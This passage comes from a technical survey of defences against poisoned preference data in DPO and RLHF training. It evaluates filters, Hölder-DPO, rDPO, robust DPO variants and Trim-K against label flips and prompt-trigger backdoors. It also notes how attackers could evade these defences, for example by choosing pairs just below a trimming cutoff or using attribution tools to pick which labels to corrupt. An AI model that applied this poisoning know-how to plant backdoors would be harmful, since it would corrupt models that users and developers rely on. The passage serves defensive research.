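Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on their own poisoned data at a poisoning rate of 5%. All three came mainly from research on image classifiers, and none removed the poison reliably.

The embedding filter uses each example's embedding, the numbers that a network's last layer computes for it. In an image classifier, the trigger determines the network's output, so the network represents it strongly. Poisoned images then lie far from clean ones along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and a developer can delete the most extreme examples. The language models' embeddings showed no such separation, even when the backdoor worked.

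The gradient filter groups examples by their last-layer gradients and drops small, isolated groups. The dataset in this test had more than 2,000 poisoned pairs, but the only groups made up mostly of poisoned pairs contained one to five pairs each.

The loss filter deletes the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, on the assumption that the model will fit a small number of false labels badly. It missed most of the poisoned pairs. Deleting low-loss pairs caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had selected the clearest pairs, but did poorly when the attacker had chosen pairs at random or by gradient direction.

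The DPO gradient may explain why low-loss pairs were the better place to look. All triggered pairs teach the model the same thing, so a model that has learned the backdoor fits them well. Many high-loss pairs are probably honest ones on which annotators disagree. Even catching 60% of the poisoned pairs may not be enough, because the remaining 40% would still be 2% of the dataset. On Mistral, poisoning a selected 1% produced a reward gap of 4.57 between ordinary and triggered prompts, compared with 6.22 for 4%.

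Preference data also has no classes. A picture of a dog labeled "cat" is an outlier among the pictures with that label, but a flipped pair consists of two ordinary responses, and neither belongs to a group where it would look out of place. This probably helps explain why the image methods failed.

### Newer detectors

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors on poisoned preference data for image generators. The best one measured how far the preferred image's embedding lay from those of clean images. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, it caught 23.8% of the poisoned ones. If 1,000 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 were poisoned, a developer using it would delete 4,950 clean pairs and 238 poisoned ones. Another embedding detector caught 2.6% of the poisoned pairs, fewer than random deletion would have.

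Detectors do better when the false labels fall at random. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a loss that gives little weight to pairs the model fits very badly. In the paper's analysis, a flipped pair's influence is multiplied by an extra factor of σ(m)^γ, where m is the margin in favour of the labelled response and γ is usually 2. Ordinary DPO gives a flipped pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.98, and the extra factor with γ = 2 reduces it to about 0.0003. After training, the method estimates what share of the labels is false and flags that share of the pairs, choosing those the model considers least likely.

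On film reviews with randomly flipped labels, the method estimated the flip rate accurately up to 20% but underestimated it above that. With 40% of labels flipped, it estimated 24%, and 93% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. Deleting those pairs would remove just over half of the flips and leave about 24% of the remaining labels false. Detection was almost perfect on a cleaned-up version of Anthropic's comparisons with random flips added.

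Fujisawa and colleagues also used the method to estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's original comparisons were wrong. Deleting the flagged pairs improved every training method they tried, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. In many of the deleted pairs, the model should have refused the request but both responses supplied the information, so these comparisons may have been ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

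Hölder-DPO assumes that a well-trained model gives false labels a very low probability. A backdoor violates this assumption because the model can learn to fit the triggered pairs perfectly. The method might then rank those pairs among the cleanest in the dataset. The experiments covered only randomly flipped labels.

*SAFER* (2025) looks for signs of bad data in a reward model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into features people can more easily interpret, to find problematic or unusually influential annotations. An attacker could use the same tool to choose which pairs to corrupt.

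### Relabelling, provenance and prompt checks

A developer could have trusted people relabel a random sample, but this could easily miss a small attack. If an attacker flipped 212 of 42,537 labels, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about five flipped labels. If the trusted annotators agree with honest crowdworkers 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers did, they would also disagree with about 370 honest labels, give or take 15, and that chance variation is larger than any change five flips could cause.

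Relabelling works better when the developer knows who labelled what. If a worker reversed every label, agreement on 100 of their relabelled pairs would fall from about 63 to 37, which is easy to notice. But if someone supplied 4% of this dataset's labels and reversed 212 of them, agreement would fall only to about 60. Relabelling also wouldn't catch the content injection attack in *PoisonBench*, in which the labels could still be correct.

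Provenance records show where each prompt, response and label came from. A developer can use them to check individual workers and to delete everything from a source that turns out to be dishonest. Comparing a copy's fingerprint with that of the original file would also reveal changes made by whoever republished it, but not false labels already in the original. After the UltraFeedback scoring error, developers could have used such records to check whether their copies were derived from the faulty scores. None of the studies described here measures how well relabelling or provenance records work against an attack.

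Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking that nobody has altered the prompts. They argue that an attacker who can't insert a trigger has to use plain label flips, which had to cover about 25% of the data in their experiments. They didn't test this check. It should work when the developer writes the prompts and can compare them with the originals, but not when annotators write their own, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

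### Correcting the loss for random flips

A developer may know roughly how many labels are wrong without knowing which ones. Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO for this case. They assume that each label is flipped independently with a known probability ε below one half.

Let m be the margin in favour of the response that is really better, and let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss when the label is correct. If the label is flipped, the loss is ℓ(−m). The corrected loss combines the loss for the observed label, with weight a, and the loss for the opposite label, with weight b. Averaged over random flips, it is

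[ (1 − ε)a + εb ] · ℓ(m) + [ εa + (1 − ε)b ] · ℓ(−m)

This should equal ℓ(m), the loss on clean data. The first bracket must therefore be 1 and the second 0, which gives

a = (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) and b = −ε / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 10%, the observed label gets a weight of 1.125 and its reverse gets −0.125. The errors cancel on average, although the loss on any single pair can still be wrong.

The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), here 0.125, to the weight of every pair in the gradient. At a margin of 4, this raises a correct label's weight from 0.02 to 0.14 and a flipped label's from 0.98 to 1.11. Each flipped pair therefore does more harm than under ordinary DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. But nine correct labels have a combined weight of 1.29, more than the one flipped label's 1.11. Under ordinary DPO, their combined weight would be 0.16, so the margin would shrink.

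The correction requires more data. At a flip rate of ε, Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so matching the accuracy of clean data takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is about 1.6 times as many when ε is 10% and 25 times as many when it is 40%.

The method worked well on the random flips it was designed for. In the film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as after training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. Applying the same correction to the reward model raised PPO's score on the flipped data from 0.78 to 0.94.

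### When the flips are concentrated

The correction relies on flips being spread evenly. Suppose the model can't tell pairs of one kind apart, and a share p of their labels favours the better response. The corrected loss then fits a probability of

(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example with ten kinds of prompt, reversing 10% of labels at random lowered p from 73% to 68%, and the formula restores it to 73%.

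Now suppose the attacker uses the same number of flips to reverse every label for one kind. On the other nine kinds, p is still 73%, but the formula raises it to 79%. On the targeted kind, p is 27%, and the formula lowers it to 21%. Ordinary DPO would learn a margin of −1 there, while rDPO would learn −1.32. The correction therefore makes the model more confident in the attacker's answer.

A backdoor is an extreme case because every pair containing the trigger has a false label. This fits the earlier *PoisonBench* result that rDPO gave almost no protection against a backdoor.

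### Distributionally robust DPO

Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss on the dataset, while distributionally robust methods minimise the worst average loss over all datasets within some distance of it. The idea is that the clean dataset is probably within that distance, so a policy that does well on all of these datasets should do well on clean data.

The effect depends on which changes count as nearby. *TPO* includes a simple version in which a fraction ρ of each pair's label may be reversed. Reversing a label changes the loss from ℓ(m) to ℓ(−m), which is an increase of exactly m. The worst case reverses as much as it can when m is positive and nothing when it is negative, so the loss becomes

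ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

The loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), the same margin at which conservative DPO stops, so this version has the same weakness against backdoors. The full method also accounts for changes in the prompts and in the mix of data groups.

Two other versions of DPO, KLDPO and WDPO, were designed for differences between training data and real use, not for false labels. KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with above-average losses. This helps if those pairs are difficult but honestly labelled, but a clear pair with a flipped label also has a high loss, so it can get more weight too. WDPO penalises policies whose loss changes a lot when the features change slightly. In the log-linear setting, this discourages the policy from moving far from the reference policy.

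*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. DPO, a method for noisy data, including wrongly ordered pairs. Despite its name, it gives less weight to pairs with high losses, the opposite of KLDPO. At the usual setting, it multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(m) and a factor shared by all pairs. The weight of an extreme flip therefore goes to zero, which is hard to reconcile with Fujisawa and colleagues' listing of Dr. DPO among the methods that never fully discount such a flip.

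Discounting pairs with high losses, as Dr. DPO does, helps while most labels are honest. If most labels of one kind are false, the model learns to fit them, and Dr. DPO discounts the honest pairs because they now have the high losses.

In *TPO*'s test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the best method depended on the attack, even among attacks that only flipped labels. rDPO did best against random flips. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest margins, Dr. DPO did well at low poisoning rates and TPO did best at high ones.

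### A guarantee against arbitrary corruption

Mandal and colleagues make no assumption about which comparisons are corrupted, but they do assume that the defender knows ε, the largest share of comparisons that the attacker can alter. They fit a reward model and then train a policy with offline reinforcement learning, rather than using DPO. Their guarantee, like rDPO's, holds for a linear setting.

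They fit the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. Fit the reward model.
2. Find the fraction ε of comparisons that it explains worst, and set them aside.
3. Refit on the rest, and repeat until the fit hardly improves.

Before doing this, they rescale and filter the features, because an attacker who can edit responses could otherwise give a few comparisons a huge influence. They then train the policy with a method that also tolerates corrupted data. When coverage is weaker, they choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable of a set of plausible reward functions. DPO-COV, the method of Chen and colleagues described earlier, combines similar caution with a noise term for each label.

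The guarantee limits how much less reward the policy earns than the policy it is compared with. Its strength depends on coverage.

| Coverage of the dataset | Loss of reward grows in proportion to | Corruption needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good in every direction of the feature space | Almost ε | About half as much |
| Bounded "generalised coverage ratio", a weaker condition | √ε | A quarter as much |
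| Low relative condition number, also weaker | ε^(1/4), when ε is small | A sixteenth as much |

With 1% corruption, these terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors that grow with the number of features and the length of the task. The method in the last row is also impractical because the number of times it must run a complete offline learning algorithm grows as d⁵/ε³, which is about 10²⁰ for 768 features and 1% corruption.

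Like rDPO's guarantee, the strongest of these guarantees requires honest comparisons to vary in every direction of the feature space, so it doesn't apply when the trigger never occurs in honest data. Trimming the pairs that a reward model fits poorly would probably miss the poison, as with the loss filter, because the model can fit triggered pairs very well.

### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published defences based on the same fact as their attacks, that a flip in log-linear DPO shifts the gradient by βv, where v is the pair's feature difference. The length of that shift is the pair's impact score:

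s = β · ‖v‖

Reversing the label changes the sign of v but not its length, so an attacker who only flips labels can't change the scores. A developer can therefore calculate every score from the possibly poisoned dataset before training.

Trim-K ranks the pairs by impact score, deletes the top K and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. The developer chooses K, which should be at least the number of flipped labels. The method removes the pairs on which a flip could do the most damage, without trying to identify which ones were flipped.

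This leaves two sources of error in the gradient. One is the bias from the defence, since deleting honest pairs changes what the model learns even if nobody attacked. The other is the surviving attack, which consists of the flips among the pairs that were kept. If N is the number of pairs and δ is the highest score among those kept, then

bias from the defence ≤ ( Kδ + the sum of the K deleted scores ) / N

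surviving attack ≤ Kδ / (N − K)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 100 have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0.2. Without a defence, an attacker with 100 flips can shift the average gradient by up to 0.1. Trimming the 100 highest-scoring pairs lowers this to 0.022 but can add a bias of up to 0.12. The total error is therefore guaranteed only to be at most 0.142, which is a worse guarantee than the 0.1 without a defence.

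In every case, not just this example, the bound on the bias alone is at least as large as the most that K flips could do to undefended DPO. The actual bias is usually smaller, because the bound assumes that deleted and kept pairs push in opposite directions at full strength. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't establish which method is better, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

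Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the top K less weight. The pair with rank r gets a weight of

exp( −(K + 1 − r) / τ )

if r is at most K, and a weight of 1 otherwise. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the settings in the main experiment, the highest-ranked pair gets a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway down the top K gets 0.30, and the last gets almost 1. A smaller τ makes the method more like Trim-K, and a larger one makes it more like ordinary DPO.

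Both methods also have a regularised version that adds the penalty used in the theory of attacks, on distance from the reference policy. The penalty makes the trained policy less sensitive to any remaining error in the gradient, but it also limits what the policy learns from uncorrupted comparisons. *The Alignment Illusion* makes the related objection that regularisation in general weakens an attack but doesn't change its direction.

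### Results with 30% of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues tested the defences against the three SHP attacks described earlier. Each attack flipped 48,000 of the 160,000 labels, either at random, on the pairs with the highest impact scores, or in a pattern meant to steer training toward a target policy. The target policy differed from the reference policy in the opposite direction to what the honest labels taught. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better.

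| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Regularised Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
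| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K worked best against flips on the highest-impact pairs, where it reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the easiest case for it, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it deletes. The remaining 0.018 is entirely bias from the defence, since Trim-K with K = 48,000 gave the same divergence on clean data.

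Trimming alone was worse than doing nothing against the targeted attack. It deleted only 42% of the pairs with flipped labels, so the share of false labels fell only from 30% to about 25%. It also deleted 27,768 pairs with unflipped labels that had a large influence on training.

Regularisation helped much more. Alone, it reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296, and adding Trim-K reduced it by a further 9%, to 0.1176. To check that the impact score mattered, Yang and colleagues also deleted the same number of pairs at random. Deleting by score gave a divergence 0.009 lower than random deletion against the targeted attack, but random deletion was slightly better on clean data and with random flips.

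rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, as the analysis of concentrated flips would suggest. WDPO and KLDPO gave nearly the same result in every column, including the one with no attack. They may simply have limited how much the policy learned from any of the labels. This made WDPO the best defence against the targeted attack, at the cost of a large deviation when the data was clean.

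Yang and colleagues also gave the trimming methods and rDPO an advantage that real developers would lack by supplying the exact number or rate of flips, including zero when there was no attack.

### When the defence costs more than the attack

Yang and colleagues describe a 30% flip rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They repeated the targeted attack at lower rates on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. In these runs they measured divergence over only two responses per prompt, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

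| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Regularised DPO | Regularised Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the regularised defences moved the policy at least twice as far from the clean policy as the attack did without a defence. At 10%, they were still no better than ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They were clearly better at 20% and 30%, but most of the benefit again came from regularisation. Trim-K without regularisation was worse than ordinary DPO on all three datasets at every rate of 10% or more.

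Part of the reason is that the attacks at 5% were weak. With so few flips, the attacker could cancel only about a third of the gradient opposing the target. A developer who expects an attack of this kind and size would do better to leave the data unchanged.

K is also hard to choose. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers chose K by checking which value brought the policy closest to one trained on clean data. In 21 of 36 cases, the best value was below the true number of flips, so the guarantee no longer applied. A developer would have no clean policy for comparison and would have to guess K.

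### Large models and backdoors

Yang and colleagues did not train a language model in these experiments. Their only test beyond log-linear policies used the eight-unit network described earlier. With 30% of labels flipped, regularised Trim-K had a divergence of 0.115, compared with 0.141 for regularised DPO and 0.213 for ordinary DPO. Without regularisation, Trim-K again did worse than ordinary DPO, with a divergence of 0.297.

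Recalculating the impact scores every 500 steps, to keep them current as the network learned, reduced the divergence from 0.115 to 0.106. Doing this for a model with billions of parameters and a dataset of hundreds of thousands of pairs would take a lot of compute, and the guarantees don't cover it.

Researchers testing defences on larger models have mostly used randomly flipped preference labels. Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. It won 63% and 65% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 58% and 60%. This is useful evidence about how the defence handles careless annotators, but an attacker is unlikely to choose pairs at random if better choices are available.

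Trim-K also seems poorly suited to backdoors. The trigger is in the prompt, which both responses share, so it may hardly change the difference between their features. The score would then be no help in finding pairs that contain the trigger. Trimming might still remove some of the poison if the attacker selected pairs with large margins, because a large margin requires a fairly large difference in features. But an attacker who knew about the defence could choose pairs just below the cutoff.

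An attacker who writes or edits responses has even more freedom, because changing the responses also changes the impact scores. Yang and colleagues' guarantees and the certificates described earlier cover only label flips.

None of the studies described here applied Trim-K, Hölder-DPO or Mandal and colleagues' method to a language model with a preference backdoor. The attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues would be a natural test, since it needs only 212 selected pairs and a seven-billion-parameter model. A useful test would measure both harmful responses with the trigger and ordinary helpfulness, because a defence could appear to work just by preventing the model from learning much from its preference data.
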